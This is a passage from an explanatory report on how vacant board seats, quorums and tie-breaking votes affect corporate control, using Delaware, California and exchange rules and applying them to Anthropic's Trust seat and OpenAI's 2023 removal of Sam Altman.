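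*Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026), which draws on votes on the blockchain network Polkadot, treats a quorum as the turnout at which the votes cast are good enough evidence of what absent voters want. The same lead may therefore be decisive at high turnout but not at low turnout. Unlike an absent member, an empty seat has no occupant whose opinion anyone could estimate, which seems to favour leaving it out of the count. But if a particular body fills the seat, that body may well have predictable views, and leaving the seat out ignores them.

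A company can also set the quorum at a fixed number below a majority of its seats. On a full nine-seat board, lowering the quorum from five to four means that six directors, rather than five, must stay away to prevent a vote. The quorum then stays at four however many directors leave. A motion still needs at least three votes to pass, because three is a majority of both four and five. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) mentions that a board could also have different quorums for different types of decisions. A board could set a low quorum for paying staff and a high one for changing its mission, though its members might then disagree about which quorum applied to a particular decision.

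### Tie-breaking votes and odd numbers

Without a tie-breaking vote, a tied motion fails and nothing changes. A tie therefore keeps a chief executive in office when half the board wants to dismiss them, but it also blocks a budget that the chief executive needs approved.

A tie-breaking vote helps its holder pass motions but not block them. On a board of six, the holder can pass a motion with three votes, including their own, while opponents need four. If the other five directors voted by coin toss, a motion the holder supported would pass 81% of the time with the tie-breaking vote and 50% without it. A motion the holder opposed would fail 81% of the time either way.

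A tie-breaking vote lets the company keep making decisions and makes it clear in advance who will settle a disagreement, but it gives the holder's side less reason to compromise. The holder may also gain from an empty seat. On a full seven-seat board, a holder who loses four to three has no tie to break. If one of the four opponents resigns, the vote is tied at three each and the holder can break the tie. Anthropic gives this vote to its chief executive, as loops noted, so the person the board supervises has more power while an opponent's seat stays empty. Giving the vote to a chair who does not run the company would avoid that conflict, but would still favour whichever side chose the chair.

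Some companies try to prevent ties by having an odd number of seats. This favours the larger side, or whoever chooses the last director, as the factions at Loew's recognised when they agreed on a neutral thirteenth director. But the first vacancy leaves an even number of directors, so ties become possible again, and cutting the empty seat does not change that. Absences have the same effect. If seven directors each attend 80% of the time, about half of the meetings with a quorum have an even number of directors present.

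Some evidence links odd numbers of members to better oversight. He and Luo (2018), in *Agency problems in firms with an even number of directors*, found that Chinese boards with an even number of directors met less often and had more absences. Their companies also had more loans and deals that moved money to insiders. *The Even-Odd Nature of Audit Committees and Corporate Earnings Quality* links odd-numbered audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts, to fewer corrections of past financial statements. Neither finding shows that adding or removing one director would improve a board. Some boards may be even-numbered because nobody replaced a director who left, and the neglect that left the seat empty could also explain the weak oversight.

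## Who fills an empty seat, and by when

When a director leaves, someone must have the power to choose a successor and a suitable person must agree to serve, unless the company abolishes the seat. Delaware law has detailed rules on the departure and the power to choose, but almost none on how long filling or abolishing the seat may take.

### When a seat becomes empty

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, directors whose terms have expired stay in office until someone elects their successors, unless they resign or the voters remove them first. Because of this holdover rule, a missed election creates no vacancies, and the old directors keep their votes. California's nonprofit law has the same default, according to Justia's *2009 California Corporations Code* (2009).

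The rule does not apply to a resignation, because a resignation ends the director's time in office whether or not a successor is ready. It takes effect when delivered to the company, unless it names a later date or an event.

FindLaw's *Del. Ct. May Appoint Custodian When Shareholder Deadlock Bars Election* describes a family company whose shareholders were so divided in 1998 that they elected nobody, so all nine incumbent directors stayed on. The five directors from outside the family left during 1999, leaving only the four family members as holdover directors, one fewer than a majority of nine.

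When a director stops coming to meetings without resigning, the seat still counts as filled, so nobody can elect a replacement. California lets a nonprofit's board declare such a seat vacant, but only if, when the director was elected, the bylaws allowed removal for missing a set number of meetings.

### Who may choose the successor

A company with shareholders normally fills board seats at the annual election that the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* requires. Between elections, section 223 lets a majority of the remaining directors fill a vacancy, even if they are too few for a quorum, and a sole remaining director can do it alone. Farley could therefore have appointed colleagues to his three-seat board by himself, although he could not issue himself shares. The charter or bylaws can change these rules.

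When a seven-seat board has only three directors left, two of them can choose four new directors, who will then be a majority. In Delaware, while the directors in office are less than a majority of the seats, holders of at least 10% of the voting shares can ask the Court of Chancery to order an election to fill the empty seats or replace anyone the remaining directors have chosen. Once four of the seven seats are filled, this rule no longer applies to further appointments.

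If a class of shares elects particular directors, the default rule is that a majority of those still in office can fill an empty seat among them, or the last one can do so alone. The rest of the board has no say. The three directors elected by Anthropic's Trust could therefore fill its fourth seat by two votes to one, unless the company's documents reserve the choice for the Trust. If all of a class's directors have gone, the board cannot replace them under section 223, and the choice returns to whoever holds the shares.

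The date of a resignation can also determine who picks the successor. When a director's resignation takes effect on a future date, the sitting directors, including the one leaving, can vote on a replacement in advance. Suppose a board of seven is split four to three and one of the four resigns. If the resignation takes effect later, the four can elect a like-minded successor before their colleague leaves. If it takes effect immediately, the remaining six are split three to three, and neither side can fill the seat without winning a vote from the other.

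If a nonprofit's directors are its only members, there are no outside members to fill an empty seat when the board doesn't. The directors may also be able to fill the seat by acting as members, and Delaware's default rules are looser for members' meetings than for board meetings. A third of the members is a quorum, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Under a literal reading, two of six directors could elect a seventh with the other four absent. A nonprofit can prevent this by setting a higher quorum for members in its bylaws.

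California law is more specific about how to fill a vacancy. When too few directors remain for a quorum, Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5224* lets them fill a vacancy by unanimous written consent or by a majority vote at a meeting with proper notice, and a sole remaining director can fill it alone. If the nonprofit has voting members, they can fill any seat the directors have left empty, at any time. By default, only the members can replace a removed director. This prevents a board from removing a critic and then naming the successor, but a nonprofit without members lacks that protection.

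### Finding a candidate or cutting the seat

The statutes do not say how to search for a director, and a company in trouble may not find one, as Farley discovered. Delaware also lets a company narrow its choice by setting qualifications for directors in its charter or bylaws. A ban on owning shares in any AI company, for example, would rule out many people who know the industry well.

A board that doesn't want to replace a director can often reduce the number of authorised seats instead. In California, a reduction does not end a sitting director's term early unless it also provides for that director's removal.

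A seat that belongs to a particular appointer is harder to cut. If Anthropic abolished only the Trust's empty seat, the Trust would have three of six seats and lose the majority that the company has promised it. To keep the promise, the company would also have to abolish a seat that someone else fills, leaving the Trust with three of five.

### Which seats have a deadline

Neither Delaware nor California sets a deadline for filling an ordinary vacancy. Delaware's closest rule covers missed elections at companies with shareholders. If the company still has not held an election 30 days after the date set for its annual meeting, any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery to order one. If no date was set, they can ask 13 months after the last election. An order forces the company to hold a vote, but the vote may not fill every seat. Under the statute, a failure to elect enough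 directors does not undo the company's otherwise valid acts.

Nonprofits do not have even this timetable. Any member can ask the court to order an election without waiting 30 days, but only if the bylaws name an election day and the nonprofit has missed it.

OpenAI therefore did not miss a statutory deadline when it went months in 2023 without replacing three directors. Anthropic's Trust had not missed one either by October 2026, although loops noted that its seat had been empty since May.

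Stock exchanges and the laws of some other countries do set time limits for filling a seat, but only to maintain a minimum number of directors or a required kind of director.

| Rule | What it protects | Time allowed | If the company misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Rule 5605, board | A majority of independent directors | Until the next annual meeting or one year, whichever is sooner, but at least 180 days | Delisting proceedings |
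| Nasdaq Rule 5605, audit committee | At least three members, all independent | The same | Delisting proceedings |
| UK Companies Act 2006, section 156 | One director at a private company, two at a public one | One to three months from a government direction | A criminal offence, with a fine for the company and the officers at fault and a further daily fine |
| India's Companies Act 2013 and its rules, independent directors | The required number at listed and some other public companies | Three months after a resignation or removal | 50,000 rupees plus 500 a day, up to 300,000 for the company and 100,000 for an officer |
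| India's Companies Act 2013 and its rules, woman director | The one woman whom certain companies must have on the board | Three months or the next board meeting, whichever is later | The same |

Anthropic applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, an American exchange, and they began trading on November 19, 2026, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Nasdaq's cure period, the time a company has to fix a breach, covers a single vacancy, and the company must notify the exchange immediately. If an independent director leaves on March 1 and the next annual meeting is on June 1, the company has until August 28, 180 days after the departure. If the meeting is on December 1, the company has until that date.

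The period starts only if the vacancy breaks the independence rule. If a seven-member board loses one of its four independent directors, three of the remaining six are independent, which is not a majority. If it had started with five, four of the six would be independent, and Nasdaq would let the seat stay empty indefinitely.

Anthropic faces even looser requirements. It describes itself as a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, and Nasdaq exempts such companies from the rule that a majority of directors be independent. The audit committee rule still applies, although a newly listed company has up to a year to meet it in full. Neither rule requires a vacant mission seat to be filled unless the vacancy leaves the audit committee short of members.

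In Britain, the Secretary of State, a government minister, can direct a company to appoint a director but cannot choose who it is. The time limit runs from that direction, not from the vacancy. The power applies only when a company has fewer directors than the law requires. A charity limited by guarantee with seven board seats and one remaining director has enough directors under the Companies Act, though its own articles may stop that person from doing much.

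India comes closest to setting a real deadline for filling a particular seat, but a company that still has enough independent directors does not have to replace one who leaves. The penalties, as amended in 2020, are small. The company's penalty grows by 500 rupees a day and reaches its cap of a few thousand dollars after 500 days. That would hardly affect a large AI developer, whereas delisting from Nasdaq could cut it off from many of its investors.

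A California rule can force a nonprofit to appoint a director, although it sets no deadline. No more than 49% of the directors may be people the organisation pays for other work, or their close relatives. On a board of seven, three such directors make up 43%. If one of the other four leaves, the share rises to 50%, which breaks the rule, and a court can order the election of additional directors.

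### When nobody acts

Courts can do a lot to help a board that has stopped working, but much less about one that keeps operating with an empty seat.

If a Delaware company has no directors, any officer or shareholder can call a shareholders' meeting or ask the Court of Chancery to order an election. At an election ordered under section 211, the voters who turn up count as a quorum whatever the company's documents say, so opponents cannot block the election by staying away. The court can punish disobedient directors for contempt, but under section 227 it can fine the company no more than $5,000. When people disagree about whether a seat is vacant, a shareholder or director can ask the court to decide whether a resignation, removal or election was valid.

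The court can also appoint a custodian to keep the business going, which is a stronger remedy. Section 226 allows this when shareholders are too divided to elect successors to directors whose terms have ended, or when a split among the directors is causing or threatening irreparable harm and the shareholders cannot end it. Until 1967, Delaware's courts had to use a receiver instead, with powers designed for insolvent companies. In a 1982 opinion published by Justia, the state's Supreme Court called receivership a "drastic" remedy for a solvent company.

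The family company with four holdover directors met the test for divided shareholders. Two of the four siblings refused to attend the 1999 annual meeting, which was then cancelled, and the other two asked for a custodian. The court held that it could appoint one because the shareholders' deadlock kept them from electing enough directors for a quorum.

Such orders are hard to get quickly. According to RLF's *Delaware Custodians* (2022), an applicant generally has to show a deadlock that has lasted a significant time and that milder measures cannot resolve. At TransPerfect, the two directors were deadlocked and so were the shareholders, but according to Delaware Litigation's *chancery refuses to appoint temporary custodian for deadlocked company* (2014), the court declined to appoint an interim custodian before the trial. The court eventually ordered the sale of the company even though it was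 solvent and quite profitable, according to Delaware Business Court Insider's *Chancery Orders Sale of Solvent Company to Resolve Board Deadlock* (2015).

None of this would help someone who wanted Anthropic's Trust to fill its seat, because six directors can hold meetings and one shareholder's delay in voting is not a division among shareholders. But the trustees might disagree with each other. If shares are registered in the names of several trustees who split evenly over how to vote them, Delaware's default rule lets any of them ask the court to appoint an extra person to break the tie, unless the trust agreement sets a different rule.

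California courts can add a provisional director to a nonprofit's board instead of putting someone in charge of the organisation. Under Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5225*, the board must have an even number of directors who are equally divided, and the split must be endangering the organisation or preventing it from operating effectively. The provisional director must be impartial and cannot be a member or creditor of the organisation, or a close relative of a director or the judge. They have a full vote until the deadlock ends, unless the court or a majority of the members removes them sooner.

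An empty seat can bring a board under this rule, because a board that drops from seven directors to six can split evenly. But the court can act only on an even split, so a minority that loses a vote three to two gets no help, however many seats are empty.

### Who can ask a court to step in

Under Delaware's section 226, any shareholder can apply for a custodian, with no minimum holding. At a nonprofit, any member can apply. If the directors are the only members, only they can apply, and donors, employees and the public cannot. If the nonprofit is a charity, the applicant must send a copy of the application to Delaware's attorney general within a week of filing it. The section does not give the attorney general a right to apply, although state attorneys general have wider powers to protect charitable property.

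California gives outsiders a larger role. Any director, or members with a third of the votes, can ask for a provisional director. The attorney general must receive notice of the case and can join it or start one.

A director can also sue over a breach of the charity's trust. In *Turner v. Victoria*, California's Supreme Court held that a director who brings such a case keeps the right to continue it after leaving the board (Guerrero, 2023). Otherwise the other directors could end the case by declining to re-elect the person who brought it. Even so, it would be difficult to show that leaving one seat empty was in itself a breach of trust.

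A director of a California nonprofit may not resign if this would leave it without any directors, except after notice to the attorney general (Counsel Stack, *California § 5226*). If all the directors of a nonprofit without members resign, die or become incompetent, any "party in interest" can ask a court to appoint new ones. Delaware would let an officer of such a nonprofit ask for an election, but it is unclear who would vote in it, because the members left when the directors did.

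### Writing a deadline into the documents

The law sets no deadline for filling an ordinary seat, so a company that wants one has to write its own. The people who gain from a vacancy have no reason to fill it quickly, and they may include the directors or managers whom the missing director would have supervised.

A fixed deadline for filling a seat, such as six months, makes delay visible and gives the appointer a date to work towards. The appointer can ignore the deadline if nothing happens when it passes. But if the board then loses the power to act, an appointer can paralyse the company by leaving one seat empty.

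A default appointer avoids that problem by filling the seat when the time runs out. England's Charity Commission, for example, can appoint a trustee when vacancies leave a charity unable to apply for an appointment itself. But this moves power to the default appointer, who may want a different sort of director. If the founders could fill a mission seat after six months, their allies among the appointers would have a reason to block every candidate until then. A court or an outside charity would be a safer choice, but would probably know less about the company.

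The default appointee also needs some protection from the original appointer. Under federal law, once the attorney general's interim choice for United States attorney, a district's chief federal prosecutor, has served 120 days, the district court can appoint a temporary one. When judges in New Jersey did so in July 2025, the Justice Department fired their appointee the same day. A trust that can remove its directors at will could do the same to a default appointee, unless the charter guaranteed a minimum term.

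Another approach is to limit what a depleted board may do. Under Britain's standard articles, a board below its quorum may only appoint more directors or call a members' meeting to appoint them. A company could set the floor above its quorum and also allow urgent business. With a floor of five on a seven-seat board, the restriction would begin after three departures, whereas the default quorum fails only after four.

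That protects the mission from a small remnant of the board, but it also makes it easier for directors to disable the board by resigning. Somebody also has to decide what is urgent. Payroll clearly is, but dismissing a chief executive is open to dispute, since four directors might think it could not wait while the chief executive insisted that it could. If a court later disagreed with the directors, the dismissal might be invalid.

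The easiest option is to keep a standing list of candidates. The appointer vets several people before a director leaves, so the search does not start from nothing. But people on the list take other jobs, buy shares or lose interest, so someone has to keep checking it. An unwilling appointer can also still refuse to choose anyone from the list.

Delaware law also appears to let a charter preserve an appointer's voting power while its seat is empty, because directors elected by a class of shares can have more than one vote each. If a class had three of its four directors left and they shared four votes, the class would keep four of the board's seven votes, and nobody would gain control from a delay in filling the seat. But the appointer would have less reason to fill it, and the board would still lack a fourth director's judgment.

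The main objection to deadlines is that they produce rushed or weak appointments. An appointer with a week left may accept whoever is available, and a poor director can stay for years, while a seat left empty for six months may do little harm if the remaining directors work well together. This objection is serious for a 30-day deadline but weaker for a six-month one, especially if directors give notice and the search starts before they leave.

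A company can reduce the risk further by letting the appointer meet the deadline with an interim director, whose term ends after a few months unless the appointer confirms the choice. The interim director restores the balance of votes while the search continues, but may hesitate to oppose the people who will decide who gets the permanent seat. A hurried choice is also easier to undo at Anthropic, whose Trust can generally remove the directors it elects, than on a self-electing nonprofit board, where the directors would have to vote out a colleague they had recently chosen.

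## OpenAI in 2023: from nine directors to six, and four votes

OpenAI's nonprofit board started 2023 with nine directors and had six by the middle of July. On November 17, with four of the six in support, it announced that Sam Altman would no longer be chief executive or a director. Those four would have been a minority of the original nine. Much of the evidence about how they reached the decision comes from a lawsuit against Altman and the company by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

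### Three departures between January and July

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left first. *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber compiled from archived web pages, tax filings and directors' online profiles, dates his departure to January 2023, although the press didn't report it until March. Hoffman cited possible conflicts with his investments. A reader commenting on the timeline says Altman forced Hoffman out, and links to a Semafor article.

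Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, resigned on March 23. A court filing on Law360 gives March 2019 as the date she joined, while Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*, a report on her testimony, gives 2020. Both date her departure to 2023. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas, left on July 13 to run for president and dropped out of the race in October.

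By November 17 the three seats had been empty for about ten, eight and four months. OpenAI had moved faster in 2018, when a new director joined the board two months after Musk left in February.

Three of the remaining six directors worked for OpenAI: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* called six unusually few for a company reportedly valued at $80 billion.

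### Why nobody filled the seats

The directors seem to have been unable to agree on replacements. In the months before Altman's removal, some of them argued with him about candidates for the three empty seats, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Willison's *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding* summarises a New York Times report that the board had been fighting for more than a year, partly over who should replace departed members. In TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about Altman, also describes a year-long power struggle over board membership. If the struggle lasted a year, it began before Hoffman left, so it can't have been only about these three seats.

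None of these accounts describes a vote on a particular candidate. An even split between the three executives and the three outsiders would explain the stalemate, because each side could have blocked the other's choices. But Sutskever later voted against Altman, and he may not have reliably sided with him in the earlier arguments either.

Lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned Sutskever under oath on October 1, 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he confirmed that he had been waiting for a moment when Altman could be replaced. Asked what he was waiting for, he answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." He said this happened after a series of rapid departures, though he could not remember exactly who had left. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but until then it "was not feasible". At the trial he again said he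 had considered it for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. A year before the removal, all nine directors were still in office.

This is the strongest evidence that the departures affected the outcome, since it comes from one of the four directors whose votes removed Altman. It is much weaker evidence about why the seats stayed empty. Sutskever benefited from the vacancies, but that does not mean he or anyone else kept them open on purpose. Altman could also have had a reason to wait if he expected friendlier directors later.

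In October 2023 a fourth seat nearly became vacant. Toner had co-written a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's products, and Altman objected to it because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. According to The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), several people said Altman misrepresented directors' views to one another by suggesting that others agreed Toner should resign. Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported removing her or asking her to leave.

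If Toner had left, the three executives would have been a majority of the five remaining directors and, voting together, could have filled every empty seat. But D'Angelo, McCauley and Sutskever would also have been a majority, enough to dismiss Altman. Sutskever's vote was therefore decisive whether or not Toner left, provided the others voted as they later did.

### The bylaws of January 2016

The only public version of the nonprofit's bylaws took effect on January 4, 2016. A copy is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California's attorney general.

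Under these bylaws the directors were also the nonprofit's members, and a director who left the board stopped being a member at once. As members, they had the exclusive right to elect and remove directors, change the bylaws and set the number of authorised seats, from one to seven. As the board, they ran the organisation and chose its officers. The rules for acting without a meeting were different for each role.

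The quorum was a majority of the directors then in office, so vacancies reduced it. With six directors in office, the quorum was four, and if only four attended, three of them could pass a motion. Delaware law would have allowed a quorum of four even on a nine-seat board, because four is more than a third of nine.

The same quorum and majority applied when the directors met as members. This prevented two of six members from electing a new director, which Delaware's default rules might allow. It also made a three-to-three split hard to break, because a vote with everyone present would tie and neither side had a quorum without the other.

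Members could fill a vacancy, but they had no deadline for doing so. Directors were supposed to stand for election every year, but the bylaws also had a holdover rule, so a tied election would have left the board unchanged.

The president or any two directors could call a special board meeting. They had to give each director at least 48 hours' notice in person, by telephone or electronically, or four days' notice by post. The notice had to state the date, place and time, but could omit the purpose. Two directors could therefore call a meeting to dismiss the chief executive without telling him its purpose, but they had to notify him and his allies on the board.

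### Nine directors under a limit of seven

A board of nine would have exceeded the 2016 limit of seven, so the members had probably changed the bylaws by 2023. They may have done so years earlier, since Loeber found eight directors in a March 2019 post on OpenAI's website and in the tax filings for 2019 and 2020. The members may instead have elected more directors than the bylaws allowed, but this seems unlikely because they could have raised the limit by a majority vote.

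The job titles in 2023 also didn't match the 2016 bylaws, which made the president the chief executive. Brockman was president, but Altman was chief executive. Those titles may have come from OpenAI's for-profit company, however, in which case they are weak evidence about the nonprofit's rules.

The bylaws in force in November 2023 are not public. They do not appear in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), which lists trial exhibits released up to May 1. The list does suggest that the charter changed. It quotes a certificate dated December 8, 2015, whose stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In the California filing, the certificate of the same date gives the purpose as funding research, development and distribution of AI technology. The version quoted in the list is probably a later one that kept the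 original date.

The number of authorised seats in 2023 is therefore uncertain too. Three open seats and six directors imply nine. Fortune (2023) wrote that the board "has six seats", which could refer only to the directors in office or mean that the members had cut the empty seats. If the limit was still seven, at most one seat was vacant. The number of seats matters only if the quorum depended on it, in which case the quorum was four directors for six or seven authorised seats and five for nine.

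The original charter provides that the nonprofit "shall not have any members", but the bylaws adopted a month later gave some of the most important powers to members. In Delaware a charter overrides conflicting bylaws, so someone challenging a decision by the members could have argued that the nonprofit had none. The argument might well have failed, since Delaware law can treat whoever votes for the directors as members, and at OpenAI those were the same six people. A later charter may also have removed the conflict.

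### Removing a director and removing a chief executive

Altman was both chief executive and a director, and removing him from each position required a different power. News reports tended to merge the two removals. Newsday (2023), for example, explained that OpenAI's structure had allowed four board members to oust the chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced both changes in one sentence, saying that Altman "will depart as CEO and leave the board of directors".

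The table applies the 2016 bylaws to a board of six.

| Decision | Who decides | Votes needed if all six attend | Signatures needed without a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | The board | 4 | 6 |
| Remove a director | The members | 4 | 4 |
| Elect a director | The members | 4 | 4 |
| Change the number of seats | The members | 4 | 4 |

The board could dismiss an officer with or without cause, subject to any employment contract. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit's board. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported his view that dismissal is appropriate if the board finds that the chief executive is not advancing the mission. But to dismiss Altman without a meeting, the board would have needed the signatures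 of all six directors, including Altman's.

Removing him as a director was easier because four of the six directors could do it by signing a document as members, without a meeting or advance notice.

Four directors could therefore have dismissed a chief executive in writing by taking the steps in the right order:

1. The four sign a consent as members, removing Altman and Brockman from the board.
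2. They deliver it to the nonprofit's secretary, its main office or its registered office in Delaware. Electronic delivery counts only if the board has already approved it.
3. The four are now the whole board, so they can sign a second consent, unanimously, that dismisses Altman as chief executive.

The second consent would have been two signatures short if the four directors had signed it first. If they had removed only Altman from the board, Brockman would still have been one of five directors and could have blocked the dismissal by refusing to sign.

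Four of the six directors could have created a committee with power over the company's officers, but doing so would still have required a board resolution, passed either at a meeting with notice to every director or with all six signatures.

### November 16 and 17

The four directors reached their decision in private. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman, according to courtroom reporting in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Sutskever later wrote a 52-page memo, most likely at D'Angelo's request, and sent it only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner in a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he feared that, if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

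On Thursday, November 16, the four signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Altman found out the next day. Piedmont Exedra reports that he was "notified in a video call", and Fortune (2024) wrote that the board dismissed him "during a virtual meeting".

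Loeber describes two surprise meetings on the Friday. In the first, attended by every director except Brockman, the board removed Altman. In the second, minutes later, it removed Brockman as a director and as chair. According to another article in Fortune (2023), Brockman posted that he had not known about the meeting to dismiss Altman. When OpenAI announced the changes that day, it listed only the remaining four as directors and said Brockman would keep his job, but he resigned in protest.

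It is unclear whether the four made the legal decision on Thursday or on Friday. If the document signed on Thursday was the decision, the Friday call only informed Altman of it. Under the 2016 bylaws, the document was valid if the four had already removed both Altman and Brockman from the board. Loeber's sequence, in which Brockman lost his seat after Altman's dismissal, would conflict with this reading unless the second call also only announced a decision the four had already made in writing.

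If the decision came at Friday's meeting, it met the quorum and voting requirements. Five of the six directors took part, one more than the quorum under the 2016 bylaws, and the four had one more vote than the three needed for a majority. The decision was more open to challenge over notice. By joining the call, Altman gave up any objection that he had not received proper notice, unless he joined only to make that objection. Brockman did not join, so he kept any such objection, and a failure to notify one director as the bylaws require can invalidate what a meeting decides.

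The four could have repaired such a mistake by calling another meeting with 48 hours' notice and winning four to two. But giving notice in the first place would have been risky, because with all six directors present they needed all four of their votes. Altman would have had two days to win over one of them, and a three-to-three tie would have left him in office.

By Monday, November 20, Sutskever had publicly expressed regret for his part in the removal and signed the employees' petition for Altman's return. This does not prove he would have changed his mind before the vote, since he was reacting to a revolt that the dismissal had caused. He testified that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. Still, the group that removed Altman lost a member within three days, so it might not have held together through a two-day notice period.

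Sutskever's change of mind could not reverse the decision by itself, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still a majority of the four directors. The board brought Altman back after more than 750 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor that had offered to hire them.

Two people involved in the removal later criticised how the board had handled it. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to Robertson and colleagues. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. The decision could still be valid despite the haste, because its validity depended on notices, signatures and the order of events, and on bylaws that outsiders have not seen.

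### How many votes a larger board would have required

The table shows how many votes it would have taken to dismiss Altman at each stage of 2023 if every sitting director had attended and a majority of those present decided.

| Period in 2023 | Sitting directors | Votes needed | Were the four enough on their own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until Hoffman left in January | 9 | 5 | No, one short |
| January to March 23 | 8 | 5 | No, one short |
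| March 23 to July 13 | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| After July 13 | 6 | 4 | Yes |

After Hoffman left, removing Altman still took five votes, and the four directors who eventually removed him had one fewer colleague who might have joined them. Zilis's departure in late March lowered the requirement to four. From then on, those four could have removed him at any time, if they had all been willing.

Hurd's departure in July did not change that threshold, but it may have made the four safer. If Hurd had stayed and sided with Altman and Brockman, the three would have needed to win over only one of the four to have four votes out of seven, enough to remove opponents from the board and elect allies. Without Hurd, winning over one director would have given Altman only three votes out of six, which was enough to save his job but not to take control of the board.

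Loeber thought the removal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had still been on the board. The four would still have won by four to three against one more opponent, and it would have taken two more to tie the vote. But a seventh director could have made a difference in other ways, for instance by warning Altman or talking Sutskever out of supporting the removal.

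Vacant seats could also have affected the quorum. If the board had nine authorised seats and the quorum was a majority of them, as under Delaware's default rule, a meeting needed five directors, so the four could not have held a valid one by themselves. On the Friday call, Altman would have been the fifth director, and his presence would have allowed the others to dismiss him. If he had left before they voted, they might have lost their quorum.

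Written consent would not have solved this problem directly. Under the Farley ruling, the directors who sign must make up a quorum, so four signatures would have fallen short of the five needed, even after Altman and Brockman left the board. But if the members still had their 2016 powers, the four could first have signed a consent cutting the board to four seats. A quorum based on authorised seats would then have stopped them only if they overlooked it, as Farley seems to have done.

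### If the three seats had been filled

If the board had had nine sitting directors instead of six, the four who voted to dismiss Altman would have needed a vote from one of the three additional directors. Changing the number of authorised seats would not have removed that requirement.

Whether the four would have found a fifth vote depends on who the three new directors were. Three close allies of Altman would have kept him in office, but with three people chosen by the outside directors, the board might have removed him earlier. If each new director had an independent 50% chance of supporting the dismissal, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 88%. At 20% each, it would be 49%. If they each had a 50% chance but always voted together, it would be 50%.

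If all six directors attended, a candidate needed four votes, so any new director would have needed support from both sides of an even split. That makes a board full of Altman's allies less likely, as long as Toner stayed. If she had resigned, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could have elected directors without any outsider's support.

It is hard to guess how the directors who left would have voted. Zilis considered Altman a friend and sent him a supportive message after his removal. But she had objected when OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the board beforehand, and she was uneasy about a proposed energy deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. At the trial she said it concerned her that directors who had voted against Altman were then "expelled". Sutskever evidently did not expect a majority against Altman while she and the others were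 on the board, but the board never held a vote that would have tested his estimate.

New directors could also have changed what the board knew before it voted. Much of the evidence in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and he testified that it had not occurred to him to speak to several of the people the memo mentioned. A new director with no history in the dispute might have insisted on interviewing them. The interviews could have strengthened the case against Altman, weakened it, or delayed the vote long enough for him to find out about it.

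## OpenAI since the crisis: rebuilding the board and changing the vote

The deal that brought Altman back in November 2023 left OpenAI with an even smaller board of three. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo, who kept his seat. Three years later, the nonprofit has eleven directors, a separate company board has nine, and dismissing the chief executive reportedly takes a supermajority.

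### From three directors to eleven

Until October 2025, the nonprofit's board governed the whole enterprise. The restructuring that month renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation and gave the new public benefit corporation its own board.

| Date | Joined | Left | Nonprofit (Foundation) | PBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Taylor, Summers | Sutskever, Toner, McCauley | 3 | |
| March 2024 | Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo | | 7 | |
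| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone | | 8 | |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter | | 9 | |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi | | 10 | |
| During 2025 (probably) | | Simo | 9 | |
| October 2025 | All Foundation directors except Kolter join the PBC board | | 9 | 8 |
| November 2025 | | Summers | 8 | 7 |
| July 2026 | David Vélez, Robin Vince (both boards) | | 10 | 9 |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano (Foundation only) | | 11 | 9 |

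Simo's departure is the least certain entry. She became an OpenAI executive in 2025 and probably left the board then. The eight Foundation directors OpenAI named by June 2026 included neither her nor Summers. The last two totals are correct only if nobody has since left without an announcement.

The board took about three and a half months to grow from three directors to seven. NTD reported that Altman was returning with a former head of the Gates Foundation (Desmond-Hellmann), a former president of Sony Entertainment (Seligman) and the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart (Simo). If the voting rules in the 2016 bylaws still applied, two of the three sitting directors could have elected all four, who then made up a majority of the board. The nonprofit took another ten months to reach ten directors.

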